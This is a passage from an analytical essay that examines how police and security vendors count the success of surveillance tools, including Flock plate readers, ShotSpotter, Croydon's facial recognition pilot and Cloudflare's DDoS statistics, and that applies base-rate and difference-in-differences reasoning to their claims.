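Police in Oakland, a much smaller city, reported far more alerts. Their annual report appears in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Privacy Advisory Commission Meeting Agenda* (2026) for June. In 2025, 290 Flock Safety cameras read 638,747,333 license plates and raised 1,099,837 alerts, about 3,000 a day.

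| Reason for the alert | Alerts in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen plate | 620,331 | 56% |
| Stolen vehicle | 33,235 | 3% |
| Vehicle linked to a felony | 3,779 | 0.3% |
| On a list made by Oakland police | 111,587 | 10% |
| On a list made by another agency | 330,905 | 30% |

(The report prints some of these figures under the wrong year. The ones above are those that add up to its total.)

Most of these alerts never reached an Oakland officer. The police had switched off notifications for stolen plates and stolen vehicles, 59% of the total, because they had too few staff to respond. Another 30% came from other agencies' lists, and those agencies do not always tell Oakland what happened. That leaves about 115,000 alerts, or 316 a day, that Oakland's police might have acted on for their own purposes.

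The report also lists 162 arrests. Dividing the alerts by the arrests gives 6,800 alerts per arrest, but this ratio is no more valid than the one in Los Angeles, because most of the alerts were switched off and some of the arrests probably involved no alert. Detectives also search the stored images for a suspect's car. The arrests come from a log of 425 "success stories", which is unlikely to include stops of innocent drivers. Even the successes are uncertain, since the report gives the number of vehicles recovered as 174 in one place and 25 in another.

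Oakland's police audited a sample of 496 searches and found that 98% included a case number. This is a useful check against officers searching for personal reasons, but it doesn't test whether the searches or the alerts were any good.

Bryan Culbertson, a critic of the system, argued that only about 3,000 vehicles had been stolen in the period, so the same ones must have set off alerts repeatedly, according to Guessing Headlights' *Oakland Police Swamped by Over One Million Camera Alerts*. Repeats are very likely, given what happened in Los Angeles. But 3,000 stolen vehicles is a poor denominator for a million alerts, since only 3% of the alerts were for stolen vehicles, and the official lists also include cars stolen elsewhere in California. The comparison might apply to the 33,235 stolen-vehicle alerts, which would average about 11 per vehicle.

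The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission voted 5–0 in June to send the report to the city council, with a finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. That may be true, but the commissioners could not tell from these figures how many stops the alerts caused.

### How ShotSpotter reaches 97%

An officer can usually identify a false number plate alert by looking up the vehicle, but a false gunshot alert is much harder to identify because a firecracker and a gunshot can both leave an empty street. ShotSpotter, a product of the American company SoundThinking, uses a network of microphones to listen for gunfire. Software locates loud bangs and discards those that don't resemble gunshots. The company's staff then listen to the remaining recordings and decide, usually within a minute, whether to alert the police.

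SoundThinking advertises an accuracy rate of 97% and a "false positive rate" of 0.5%, and says that an outside firm has verified both. In the Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), which SoundThinking commissioned, the figures for 2022 are 97.63% and 0.36%. They come from four steps:

1. ShotSpotter sends an alert to the police.
2. If the police think it was wrong, they can report an error to the company. They can also report gunfire that the system missed or put in the wrong place.
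3. The company reviews the report and decides whether there was an error.
4. Every alert without an accepted error report counts as correct.

The auditors checked that the company had added up these records properly. They did not send anyone to find out whether the alerts were gunfire. So the 0.36% is really two numbers multiplied together, the share of alerts that are false and the share of false alerts that the police report and the company accepts. If the police report every false alert, 0.36% of alerts are false. If they report one in ten, the true share is 3.6%, and if they report one in a hundred, it is 36%. (A real false positive rate would need the number of harmless bangs as its denominator.)

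Police can be expected to report few false alerts, because officers sent to a firecracker find nothing, which is also common after real gunfire. If ShotSpotter misses a shooting, they may have a victim or a caller who proves it. The audit's figures fit this explanation. Errors of all kinds came to 2.37% in 2022, and only about a seventh of them were false alerts. The rest were mostly gunfire that the system missed, dismissed or mislocated.

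An earlier version of the audit, Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), tested for underreporting by removing the tenth of clients that reported the fewest errors. Accuracy for 2019 fell only from 97.39% to 96.65%. This shows that the high figure isn't due to a few police departments that don't report errors. But the test compares departments that report very little with departments that report slightly more, so it can't detect underreporting if hardly any department reports the alerts at which officers found nothing.

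### What officers found in New York

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, published in June 2024, examined what officers found when they responded to alerts. The auditors counted a shooting as confirmed if the police had evidence such as shell casings, video, a victim, a witness or a 911 call. In the eight months sampled, between 8% and 20% of alerts were confirmed shootings. The auditors did not choose the months at random, so the range may not hold for other periods.

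In June 2023, officers responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 (13%) as shootings, judged 47 (5%) to be unfounded (caused by firecrackers, for example), and could not confirm the other 771 (82%). They spent about 427 hours on the 818 unfounded or unconfirmed alerts, or twice that if two officers went to each.

The 47 unfounded alerts are the best comparison with the company's figure. Not counting unconfirmed alerts, the police judged 5% of alerts to be wrong, about 14 times the 0.36% in Edgeworth's audit. New York in June may be unusual, since people set off fireworks in the weeks before Independence Day. But one would also expect a gap this large if officers write "unfounded" in their own records and nobody tells the company.

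New York's contract gives the police little reason to tell the company. It requires a score of at least 90%, which it defines as

score = alerts / (alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed)

False alerts do not lower this score and can raise it. In Manhattan in January 2022, ShotSpotter sent 102 alerts, missed 18 shootings and wrongly dismissed two, for a score of 84%. If it had also sent police to 100 firecrackers, its score would have been 202 out of 222, or 91%, and the company would have met its target.

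New York's formula resembles recall, but its numerator includes every alert for a bang that the company took for gunfire, while its misses include only shootings that the police confirmed. According to the police report in the *Privacy Advisory Commission Meeting Agenda* (2026) for April, ShotSpotter sent 4,605 alerts in Oakland in 2025 and raised none for 181 confirmed shootings inside its coverage area. New York's formula would give Oakland a score of 96%. But the police analysed 595 shootings, of which 351 had an alert. Counting only those 351 as hits, against the same 181 misses, gives a recall of 66%.

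Oakland's police calculated a much lower miss rate. They took the 181 misses and removed those on holidays, those where officers had found no shell casings, and those with "environmental factors" that might have affected the sensors. This left 45, which they reported as 8% of all shootings. Some exclusions may be fair. For example, the company does not promise to detect gunfire indoors. But the police removed cases only from the misses and left all 595 shootings in the denominator, including 61 outside the coverage area.

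### An unconfirmed alert is not a false alert

SoundThinking (2024) replied to the New York audit in an angry letter, arguing mainly that a shooting may have happened even if police find no evidence of it. It said that revolvers keep their casings, people fire from inside cars, shooters pick up their casings, and witnesses refuse to talk. The company attached recordings of unconfirmed alerts that, it said, anyone could recognise as gunfire.

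The company is right that an unconfirmed alert is not necessarily a false one, and its critics often get this wrong. A briefing on ShotSpotter from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2026) supports a claim about "false positive" reports with a study by the MacArthur Justice Center, a legal group, in which 89% of alerts in Chicago led to no gun-related crime report. But those alerts were unconfirmed, and some of them were surely gunfire. Chicago's own inspector general found evidence of a gun offence after 9.1% of alerts, which also doesn't show that the rest were false.

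The same argument also applies to the company's 97% accuracy figure. If finding nothing does not prove an alert false, it does not prove it correct either, yet the company counts nearly all such alerts as correct. The New York figures for June 2023 are consistent with a very wide range of accuracy rates.

| If, of the 771 unconfirmed alerts, | Correct alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| none were gunfire | 122 | 13% |
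| half were gunfire | about 508 | 54% |
| all were gunfire | 893 | 95% |

Even the top row is not a strict minimum, because a 911 call counted as confirmation, and a caller can also mistake a firecracker for a gun. The bottom row is still below 97%. The true figure is probably well inside the range, but it cannot be determined from these records.

Recordings chosen by the company can't narrow it down either, just as a few chosen arrests can't show how often a camera is right. The company already has the recordings, so independent experts could narrow it down by listening to a random sample of several hundred unconfirmed alerts, mixed with recordings of known gunshots and known fireworks to measure the experts' own error rate.

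SoundThinking also often says that most gunfire goes unreported, so the lack of a 911 call means little. Edgeworth's audits quote an 88% figure from the Brookings Institution, a think tank. But Brookings based its estimate on ShotSpotter data, where an alert for a firecracker with no 911 call looks exactly like an unreported shooting, so false alerts raise the estimate. Among New York's 122 confirmed shootings, only 33 (27%) had no 911 call. That share is probably too low for gunfire in general, since a call was one of the ways to confirm a shooting.

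Those 33 shootings are good evidence in ShotSpotter's favour, because the police might not have known about them otherwise. They amount to one in 28 alerts, and for each shooting, officers spent about 13 hours on unconfirmed alerts. A city could reasonably decide that finding the shootings is worth that time.

### Response times and lives saved

The company also argues that the audit measured the wrong thing, and that saving lives matters most. Faster police response is a large part of that argument. According to the Comptroller, New York officers in June 2023 arrived on average 3 minutes 50 seconds after a ShotSpotter alert and 5 minutes 28 seconds after a 911 call about shots outdoors. The difference of 1 minute 38 seconds is much smaller than the five minutes suggested by public data, which compared ShotSpotter alerts with critical emergencies of all kinds.

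SoundThinking and the police objected that people take time to call 911. That is fair, but ShotSpotter also takes an average of 43 seconds to send an alert after the bang. Measured from the bang, its advantage is 55 seconds plus however long the caller waited. If callers typically wait two minutes, ShotSpotter is nearly three minutes faster. The company called a proper comparison "unachievable", but 89 of the confirmed shootings that month had both an alert and a 911 call. Comparing the two times for each of those shootings would show how much earlier the alert came.

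Results elsewhere are less favourable. Research cited in the Ford School's briefing found no meaningful effect on response times in Detroit and mixed effects in St. Louis. People who call 911 about something else can also wait longer if officers are busy with alerts. SoundThinking denies this, but its evidence is that officers reach ShotSpotter alerts quickly, which doesn't address the other calls. In Chicago, the economists Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares found that after a district began using ShotSpotter, officers took longer to reach urgent 911 calls and were less likely to make an arrest when they got there.

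SoundThinking's *Gunshot Detection Technology* lists victims whom the police found with ShotSpotter's help, including 400 in Chicago over five years and 101 in Oakland in 2020. Many of them would have survived anyway or had help on the way, so fewer lives were saved than victims found. According to the Oakland police report behind the 101, which the company's letter quotes, officers believed that "several" of the victims survived because of the quick response. Pittsburgh's smaller figure is more convincing, because it covers only victims for whom ShotSpotter was the sole report that emergency services received. The city counted 13 of them in 2019 and 2020. Some might well have died without it, though the count does not show how many.

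If ShotSpotter saves many lives, a smaller share of the people shot should die in areas with sensors than in similar areas without them. SoundThinking, the company that sells it, tends to discuss the amount of gun violence instead, and is inconsistent about it. In its *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024), a rebuttal to a campaign group, the company called it the "wrong expectation" that ShotSpotter should reduce gun violence. Yet two months later, in its letter to the Comptroller, it cited a St. Louis County study in which reported assaults fell by about 30% in areas with sensors, along with falls in Winston-Salem and Cincinnati.

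Those are real comparisons and deserve some weight, but a company will tend to cite favorable studies. In Kansas City, the criminologist Eric Piza and colleagues compared the area covered by sensors with a weighted combination of similar places elsewhere in the city. Police collected more ballistic evidence where there were sensors, but the researchers found no significant reduction in fatal or nonfatal shootings. That is consistent with a system that helps detectives more than it deters shootings or saves lives, though deaths are rare enough that a study of one city could miss a modest benefit.

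Cities are making decisions on this evidence now. Detroit's council voted five to four in June 2026 to renew its ShotSpotter contract (WRGA, *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract*, 2026). Chicago has been without the system for two years, but in November its voters backed a return to gunshot detection (CBS News, *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*). The city council then gave officials 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*, 2026). Most respondents in one poll worried that false reports would waste officers' time (WTTW News, *New Survey Finds Support for Gunshot Detection System*, 2026). If Chicago copies New York's formula into its contract, the vendor's score will not account for false reports.

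## Would the same results have come without the system?

When a police force says that a system "led to" an arrest, it can mean that an officer used the system at some point in the case, that the system made the arrest happen sooner (in March instead of June, for example), or that the arrest would never have happened without it. A log of alerts can show that officers used the system, but the other two claims require a comparison with similar people or places where the system wasn't used.

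### Croydon's 173 arrests

From October 2025 to March 2026, London's Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition with cameras fixed to lampposts and similar structures at either end of Croydon's high street. More than 470,000 people walked past. In 24 operations, officers made 173 arrests, "one arrest every 35 minutes", and the system produced one false alert. The force also reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the same months a year earlier.

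The cameras probably mattered much more to some of the arrests the force describes than to others. One woman had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years over an assault in 2004. Ordinary policing had not found her in that time, so the cameras very likely made the difference. A 41-year-old man was wanted for a rape committed in November, after the pilot had started, so detectives were presumably still looking for him and might soon have found him. Another 37 arrests were for breaches of court-imposed conditions, and some of these depended on the stop itself. The Metropolitan Police's *100 arrests following new Live Facial Recognition pilot in Croydon* reports that officers found a registered sex offender with a mobile phone he had not registered. Without an alert, they would have had no reason to look for the phone that day, though a home visit might have turned it up later.

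Crediting the cameras with a fall in crime is a much bigger claim than crediting them with any of these arrests. Halfway through, the force said the pilot had "helped drive down crime" by 12% in Fairfield, the ward around the high street. Commissioner Mark Rowley later cited the reduction when he argued for more facial recognition (Metropolitan Police, *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*). The trade magazine Police Professional reported more cautiously that the pilot "coincided with" the fall, and that the force had offered no evidence directly linking the cameras to a 21% drop in offences against women and girls (*MPS claims crime fall during Croydon LFR pilot*, 2026).

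Comparing the same months in two years takes care of the seasons, such as the shoplifting before Christmas. It leaves in everything else that changed between the two years. Crime may have been falling all over London. The police also chose Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot. An area picked after a bad year will often have a better one next, even if nobody does anything, because part of the bad year was bad luck. (Statisticians call this regression to the mean.)

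Police were already using facial recognition in Croydon in the year before the pilot. Inside Croydon's *Met claims 103 arrests during facial recognition camera trial* (2026) points out that police vans with the same technology had visited the high street frequently for two years. The force counted 249 arrests from facial recognition in Croydon between the start of 2024 and the middle of the pilot, so about 146 came before the pilot began. The 10.5% therefore comes from comparing a period with more facial recognition to one with less. If the technology does reduce crime, this comparison would understate its full effect.

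At 35 minutes per arrest, the cameras also ran for only about 101 hours, or 2.3% of the six months. For them to have cut crime by 10.5%, their effect would have to have lasted long after officers switched them off. That is possible, since thieves may avoid a street with visible cameras at all hours, and a few prolific offenders can account for a lot of crime. But it would help to know whether crime fell more in the days after each operation than at other times.

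### Subtracting the rest of London

A standard way to remove a city-wide trend is called *difference-in-differences*. You take the change in the place that got the system and subtract the change over the same period in a place that did not:

estimated effect = change with the system − change without it

For the place without the system, one can start with the whole of London. The Greater London Authority reports 916,176 offences between April 2025 and March 2026, down from 943,843 in the previous twelve months, a fall of 2.9%. The sum is then

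−10.5 − (−2.9) = −7.6 percentage points

So if crime around Croydon's high street would otherwise have followed the London average, something specific to the area cut it by a further 7.6 points. This is only a rough estimate, because the London figure covers twelve months while the pilot figure covers six, and London includes Croydon.

The answer also depends heavily on the comparison. Crime in the whole borough of Croydon fell by 4.1% in a year, and Croydon Council's *Crime reduced by 4.1% in Croydon through strong partnerships* credits the fall largely to cooperation between the council, the police and other services. Ives (2026) reports in *Crime falling in Enfield despite continued rise of hate offences* that crime in Enfield, on the other side of London, fell by 12.6% in the first three months of 2026.

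| Comparison | Change in recorded crime | Estimated effect of the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| All London, year to March 2026 | −2.9% | −7.6 points |
| Whole borough of Croydon, over a year | −4.1% | −6.4 points |
| Enfield, January to March 2026 | −12.6% | +2.1 points |

The pilot area did slightly worse than expected when compared with Enfield. Enfield is a poor match because its figures cover a whole borough for half the pilot's period, and someone who wanted to embarrass the police could have picked it. But it shows that a London area can record a fall this large for other reasons.

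The type of crime matters too. Theft from the person fell by 23% across London in the year to June 2026, and personal robbery by 11%, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Neighbourhood crime significantly falls in London, after Met boosts local policing*. Busy shopping streets tend to have more of these crimes than residential areas. If Croydon's high street is typical, we would expect crime there to have fallen by more than 2.9% without any cameras, which would make their true effect smaller than 7.6 points.

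Difference-in-differences assumes that crime in both places would have changed by the same amount without the system. Nobody can observe that directly, but one can check whether crime in the two places moved together in earlier years. One can also repeat the calculation for places that didn't get the system. The London Datastore publishes monthly crime counts for every borough and for smaller neighbourhood policing areas, so anyone could calculate the change from one winter to the next in each area without fixed cameras. The Croydon result would be unremarkable if a fifth of those areas saw falls of 10.5% or more, but hard to dismiss if only one in a hundred did. The total number of offences is the safest figure to use, because the police changed how they group violent offences in October 2025, the month the pilot began.

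Even a perfect comparison area would not separate the effect of the cameras from the effect of the officers who came with them. Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch complained that the force's figures "mask the many officer hours behind each arrest", and officers might have cut crime by spending those hours in some other way. To find out what the cameras add, the police could send the same team to the high street on every planned day and toss a coin each morning to decide whether to switch the cameras on.

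### How soon would police have found them anyway?

The Metropolitan Police says the fixed cameras cut the average time to locate wanted people by more than half compared with its vans. But the vans also use facial recognition, so this compares two versions of the same system. The force adds that facial recognition is "significantly quicker" than ordinary tactics such as door-to-door enquiries, but gives no figure.

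It could calculate one. Suppose ordinary policing finds a constant share *h* of the people still at large each month. The chance that a wanted person is found within *m* months is then 1 − (1 − *h*)^*m*, and the average wait is 1/*h* months. Below are the results for the 173 people arrested in Croydon, using two illustrative values of *h*.

| Found each month by ordinary policing | Average wait | Of the 173, found within six months anyway |
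|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 months | about 20 |
| 20% | 5 months | about 128 |

The published figures fit both values. If the lower one is right, the cameras brought the typical arrest forward by years, and without them most of the 173 would still have been free six months later. If the higher one is right, the cameras mainly saved a few months.

An analyst could estimate the real value from police records, which should show when each person became wanted and when officers arrested them. The analyst could follow people wanted for similar offences in parts of England where no force uses live facial recognition, and see how quickly they are caught. The rate won't be constant, because the people who are easy to find are found first, so the analyst should compare someone who has been wanted for two years with others who have been wanted that long.

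The comparison would still be imperfect, since people who walk down a high street in daylight may be easier to find than most. A random test would avoid this problem. Many people on London's long watchlists are presumably wanted for minor matters. The force could leave a random tenth of these minor cases off the list for three months and see how much later officers arrest them than the people still on it. It would need to record whom it left off, because it deletes each watchlist after use. Nobody would propose this for people wanted for rape, so the test would not measure how much the cameras help in the most serious cases.

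### How Flock counts the crimes it helps to solve

Researchers have studied plate readers much more closely than facial recognition. Flock Safety, which supplies Oakland's cameras, has made two prominent claims about plate readers. In February 2024, Flock Safety's *10% of Reported Crime in the U.S. Is Solved Using Flock Technology* (2024) estimated that the company's technology was used to solve more than 700,000 crimes a year, a figure scaled up to all of its customers. Flock employees did the study, and two outside academics oversaw it. One of them, Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University, soon told 404 Media (*Let’s Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*) that he "would have done things much differently". Nhan had found the information that police departments collect "too varied and incomplete" for any meaningful statistical analysis, so he changed the direction of his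 later research on Flock.

The company also claimed that year that one more camera per sworn officer "correlates with a 9.1% increase in clearance rate", according to Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock, Ring and Atlanta’s network of more than 28,000 integrated cameras haven’t*. The clearance rate is the share of reported crimes that police count as solved, usually by an arrest. Adding one camera per officer would take a lot of cameras, around 1,800 in Atlanta. A police department that can afford so many may also have more detectives or a better laboratory, which would raise its clearance rate even without them.

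The company's newer claim is that its technology assisted in 20% of the cases that police cleared in places where it is deployed. Flock Safety's *How Effective Is Flock?* (2026) explains that the company surveyed its police customers and nearly 700 agencies replied. Agencies that track cases involving Flock gave counts, and the others estimated a percentage. The 20% comes from 307 agencies that estimated what share of their solved crime Flock had directly helped with. The company weighted each agency's estimate by the agency's caseload in FBI data, then extrapolated to all its customers.

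Weighting each department's estimate by the number of cases it clears is sensible. Suppose one department clears 9,000 cases a year and estimates that Flock helped with 10% of them, while another clears 1,000 and estimates 50%. A simple average gives 30%, but Flock would have helped with 900 + 500 = 1,400 of 10,000 cases, or 14%. The company says the FBI data give it "an objective basis" for assessing its impact, but in this example the data supply only the case counts. The percentages are still the opinions of people who chose the product and perhaps had to defend its cost to a city council.

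Agencies that like Flock may also have been more willing to respond. The company checked that respondents matched its customers in population size, but that doesn't show they were equally enthusiastic about Flock. It calls its totals "directional estimates", which is fair, but it leaves that description out of the headline.

The two claims are also hard to reconcile. The company estimates that its customers handle a little over 40% of US crime. If those customers clear cases at about the usual rate, and Flock assisted in 20% of the cases they cleared, then it assisted in about 8% of cleared cases nationally. The 2024 claim was 10% of *reported* crime. The company notes that most reported crime goes unsolved, so 10% of reported crime would be more than 20% of solved crime. Taken literally, the older claim is more than twice as large as the newer one, although the network has presumably grown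 since.

The larger problem is that both claims concern cases in which police used Flock. A case can count even if a detective checks a plate and then arrests a suspect whom a neighbour had already named. The survey also produced an estimate of about 10,000 missing people found each year with Flock's help. To test this estimate, the company repeatedly recalculated it with different random selections of the responding agencies, and got results from 8,000 to 19,600. This is a reasonable way to measure how much the total depends on which agencies replied, but it cannot show how many of those people would have been found, or come home, without a camera.

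### What happened where the cameras went up

The criminologists Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, both former police officers, describe their 2026 working paper in City Journal. They compared monthly FBI crime data for 216 police agencies that had installed fixed cameras with data for about 1,800 other agencies of similar size. Flock gave them the month in which each of the 216 agencies switched on its first camera. This is difference-in-differences again, but the design is stronger because the agencies started at different times. A single national event, such as a change in car security, is therefore much less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the cameras.

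Vehicle theft fell by about 11% in the year after the cameras went live, relative to the comparison agencies. Other property crime did not fall as much, which suggests a cause specific to vehicles rather than a general decline in crime. Clearances of vehicle theft rose by about 16%, but the rise began in the last months before the recorded start date, when the cameras could not yet have helped solve crimes. Mourtgos and Adams explain that police often buy cameras as part of a broader push against car theft, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the cameras.

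The same explanation raises a doubt about the 11%. A broader push against car theft, with a task force and more patrols, would also reduce vehicle theft and leave burglary much as it was. Comparing vehicle theft with other property crime rules out a general fall in crime, but it can't separate the effect of the cameras from that of other measures against car theft. Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026) adds that the fall was concentrated in places with the most vehicle theft beforehand, and concludes that cameras "help most where the problem is worst". That may be right, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern if cities tend to buy cameras after an unusually bad year.

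Still, this is far better evidence than the company's survey, and it is moderately favourable to the cameras. Flock supplied the data but did not fund the study. Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*, from a libertarian think tank that wants police to need a warrant for most searches of plate data, accepts that the study's design allows the causal interpretation that most earlier work lacked. (It gives the number of comparison agencies as 3,108, which may refer to a different version of the sample.)

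American police cleared 8.2% of vehicle thefts by arrest in 2023, so a 16% increase in clearances would bring the rate to about 9.5%, or roughly one more theft solved in every 75. About 14% of all clearances would then be due to the system. That share is an upper limit, given the early rise, and it is for the crime that plate readers suit best, while the company's 20% covers all types of crime. The periods differ, and an agency will usually have more cameras by its fifth year than in its first, but it seems unlikely that most of that 20% would have gone unsolved without Flock.

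The different meanings of "led to" are clearest in the results for stolen vehicles. In Flock's survey, 42% of agencies said that the company's technology was involved in recovering at least half of their stolen vehicles. Yet Mourtgos and Adams found no detectable increase in the share of stolen vehicles that police recovered, though the typical recovered vehicle came back about six hours sooner. These findings can all be true because owners find many stolen cars themselves and others turn up abandoned, so a camera can be involved in a recovery that would have happened the same evening without it. When Flock summarised the study, it reported the fall in theft and the rise in arrests, left out the result on recoveries, and cited its own survey about recoveries as pointing in the same direction.

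This is also relevant to the 337 stolen vehicles that Los Angeles police recovered after alerts. Officers would probably have found many of them anyway, though the Los Angeles cameras were in patrol cars, and Mourtgos and Adams did not study cameras of that kind.

### What two randomised trials found

Some earlier studies of plate readers show how much the result can depend on the method. According to the Reason Foundation, a before-and-after comparison of roadblocks with plate readers in Buffalo, New York, found that violent crime had fallen, but when the researchers adjusted for the season, they found that it had risen. In Atlantic City, shootings and car thefts fell after the police expanded their cameras, but the city had started another crime-fighting programme in the same month.

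Random assignment prevents most of these problems. If chance decides which streets get cameras, streets that have just had a bad year, or are about to get a task force, are equally likely to end up in either group. With enough streets, any remaining difference between the groups is probably due to the cameras.

Researchers have done this at least twice, both times more than a decade ago and with license plate readers mounted on patrol cars. Cynthia Lum and colleagues at George Mason University sent patrols with the readers to randomly chosen hot spots for car theft and found no detectable effect on theft.

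The other trial, *Combating Vehicle Theft in Arizona* (2012), is more informative because it had three groups. A special auto theft unit used plate readers on some routes and checked plates by hand on others, while the rest had ordinary patrols. With the readers, the unit checked eight times as many plates as it did by hand, and got more hits, arrests and recovered vehicles. But two weeks after the operation, theft was lower only where the unit had checked plates by hand.

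The researchers had not expected this, and it may be partly chance. Perhaps officers who check plates by hand spend longer in one place, where thieves can see them. Either way, a police force that published only its hits and arrests would have called the readers a success, even though officers without readers would have better served a resident who wanted fewer stolen cars. The Croydon figures lack a comparison group with the same officers and no cameras.

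Neither trial settles whether modern plate readers work. Both tested readers on patrol cars, which pass a road briefly, whereas a fixed camera records it all day. The trials were also small, so they could have missed a modest benefit. A city about to install a hundred cameras could cheaply run a much better trial by randomly choosing half of the suitable sites to get their cameras a year early.

### Atlanta, Denver and the critics' numbers

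Critics of plate readers use before-and-after figures too. The Atlanta Community Press Collective, a local news organisation, compared the city's clearance rates in 2021 and 2025. The number of cameras linked to the police network had grown about eightfold between 2021 and 2026, to 28,626, yet most of the rates barely moved. Robbery went from 25.5% to 25.4%, and vehicle theft from 9.9% to 10.2%. Homicide fell from 53.4% to 48%. (The police chief had announced 77.55% for 2025, and the department did not explain the difference.)

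These figures are good evidence against the boldest claims. The head of the Atlanta Police Foundation told the city council that the city's major homicide cases "are mostly all solved through the camera network". If most of those cases would have gone unsolved without the cameras, the clearance rate should have risen as the network grew, unless something else lowered it.

The figures are much weaker evidence of whether the cameras have a modest effect. There is no comparison city, and Atlanta already had cameras in 2021, since Flock had started up there in 2017. Most of the cameras in the eightfold increase are probably ordinary security or doorbell cameras, and neither the company nor the police would say how many plate readers there are. Clearance rates also vary a lot from year to year. The rate for vehicle theft fell to 3.9% in 2024, when thieves were exploiting a weakness in Kia cars,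 and was back at 10.2% a year later. Someone who started the comparison in 2024 could announce that the rate had more than doubled. A 16% improvement, like the one in Mourtgos and Adams's study, would add only about 1.6 points to Atlanta's 9.9%, which is too little to detect among swings of six points.

Denver is a more interesting case because it turned its cameras off. The city had installed more than 100 Flock cameras in May 2024, and the contract ran out at the end of March 2026. Auto Buzz Today's *Denver Shuts Down Flock Cameras, Auto Theft Declines* (2026), which draws on reporting by the television station 9NEWS, reports that thieves took 312 vehicles in April 2026, down 29% from 439 in April 2025. Opponents took this as a sign that the cameras had never done much. Serena Gonzales-Gutierrez, a city councilmember who had voted against them, said she was "not surprised".

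But vehicle theft across Colorado fell by 39%, or 521 vehicles, in the same month. That implies about 1,336 thefts statewide in April 2025 and 815 a year later. Subtracting Denver's thefts from both totals gives the figures for the rest of the state.

| | April 2025 | April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver, cameras switched off | 439 | 312 | −29% |
| Rest of Colorado | about 900 | about 500 | −44% |

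The difference-in-differences is −29 − (−44) = +15 percentage points. If thefts in Denver had fallen at the same rate as in the rest of the state, the city would have had about 246, 66 fewer than it did. Compared with the rest of the state, then, the figure that critics used against the cameras mildly supports the critics.

It is still only one month in one city. Denver's thefts had already fallen steeply while the cameras were on, so there may have been less room for a further drop. At the airport, for example, reported thefts fell from 734 in 2023 to 76 by early November 2025, according to Axios' *Reported car thefts plummet in Denver* (2025). A better test would compare Denver with the rest of Colorado in January to March 2026, when the cameras were on, and again in April to June. If Denver was already lagging by 15 points in the winter, switching the cameras off would not explain the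 gap.

Supporters have misused the same trend. Denver's mayor, Mike Johnston, often presents Flock's cameras as the biggest factor in the decline, but car thefts in the Denver area began to fall in 2023, a year before the cameras arrived. In 2023, Colorado also changed its law so that thefts of cheap cars no longer counted as minor offences, and Denver's police began letting owners share their stolen cars' GPS locations.

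### The 54 terrorist plots

American intelligence officials made a similar claim in 2013, after Edward Snowden, a former contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. They defended the agency by saying that its surveillance had helped to disrupt 54 terrorist plots and related activities. That total combined the phone records programme with another that intercepted foreigners' internet communications.

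The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body with access to classified information, examined the phone records programme. In January 2014 it reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome. Often the phone records had only confirmed what investigators already knew from other sources. The records had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect only once in seven years. He was a taxi driver in San Diego who was sending money to Somali militants, and the board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway. In a report six months later, the board judged the internet programme much more favourably. It had reviewed about 30 cases in which that programme supplied the first lead to a plot or a suspect nobody had known about.

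## What does a count of blocked attacks tell a defender?

The 54 plots were few enough for an oversight board to examine individual cases. Computer security companies count what they stop in millions or trillions, too many to check one by one. The first difficulty is working out what they count as one unit.

Cloudflare, whose network protects more than a fifth of the web, counts distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines send a target so much traffic that genuine users cannot get through. For July to September 2026, Cloudflare (2026) reported stopping 18.2 million "network-layer" attacks (floods of raw data) and 14.4 trillion HTTP requests (requests for web pages). One attack can contain millions of requests, so adding or comparing the two totals makes no sense. The totals also don't rise and fall together. The table compares that quarter with the average quarter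 in the first half of the year, which Cloudflare (2026) covered in a separate report.

| | Average quarter, Jan to June 2026 | July to Sept 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network-layer attacks | 11.6 million | 18.2 million | +57% |
| HTTP requests | 14.8 trillion | 14.4 trillion | −3% |
| Network-layer attacks above one terabit per second | about 468 | 251 | −46% |

Depending on the unit, DDoS activity rose by half, stayed flat or fell by nearly half. Cloudflare's headline figure, "8,200 DDoS attacks every hour", uses the first. Someone who runs a website probably cares more about the size of an attack than the number worldwide, and 98% of these stayed below one gigabit per second. (Cloudflare points out that this is still enough to overwhelm a server.)

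Microsoft says in *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) that each day it processes 100 trillion "signals", blocks 4.5 million new malware attempts, analyses 38 million identity risk detections and screens 5 billion emails. These figures use four different units, and only the malware figure counts things blocked. The 5 billion emails are a denominator without a numerator, because Microsoft does not say how many were malicious. The identity detections are alerts, and it does not say how many were correct. Microsoft (2026) uses the same kinds of unit in this year's edition, but also advises defenders to report how far they have reduced their exposure instead of how many patches they have deployed.

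One Microsoft figure does come with a total. Practical 365, a site for administrators of Microsoft software, reports that the company received 15.9 billion requests to create accounts in the first half of 2025, and that bots made more than 90% of them. The site also reports that Microsoft blocks nearly two million fake requests an hour. But 90% of 15.9 billion requests over six months is about 3.3 million an hour. The figures may cover different periods or services, or Microsoft may have let a large share of the bots through.

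### How one campaign becomes thousands of blocks

Cloudflare discloses that its attack count is the number of unique "fingerprints", patterns its software generates to recognise unwanted traffic. Cloudflare's *DDoS threat report for 2025 Q1* (2025) explains that a single attack or campaign may produce several. The company counted 20.5 million attacks that quarter, including 13.5 million from one campaign that lasted 18 days. In the next quarter, Cloudflare (2025) counted 7.3 million, a fall of 64%. Without that campaign, the first total would have been 7.0 million, and the count would have risen by 4%.

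Some floods have no attacker. Of the customers in Cloudflare's survey who knew where an attack had come from, 11% had caused it themselves by mistake.
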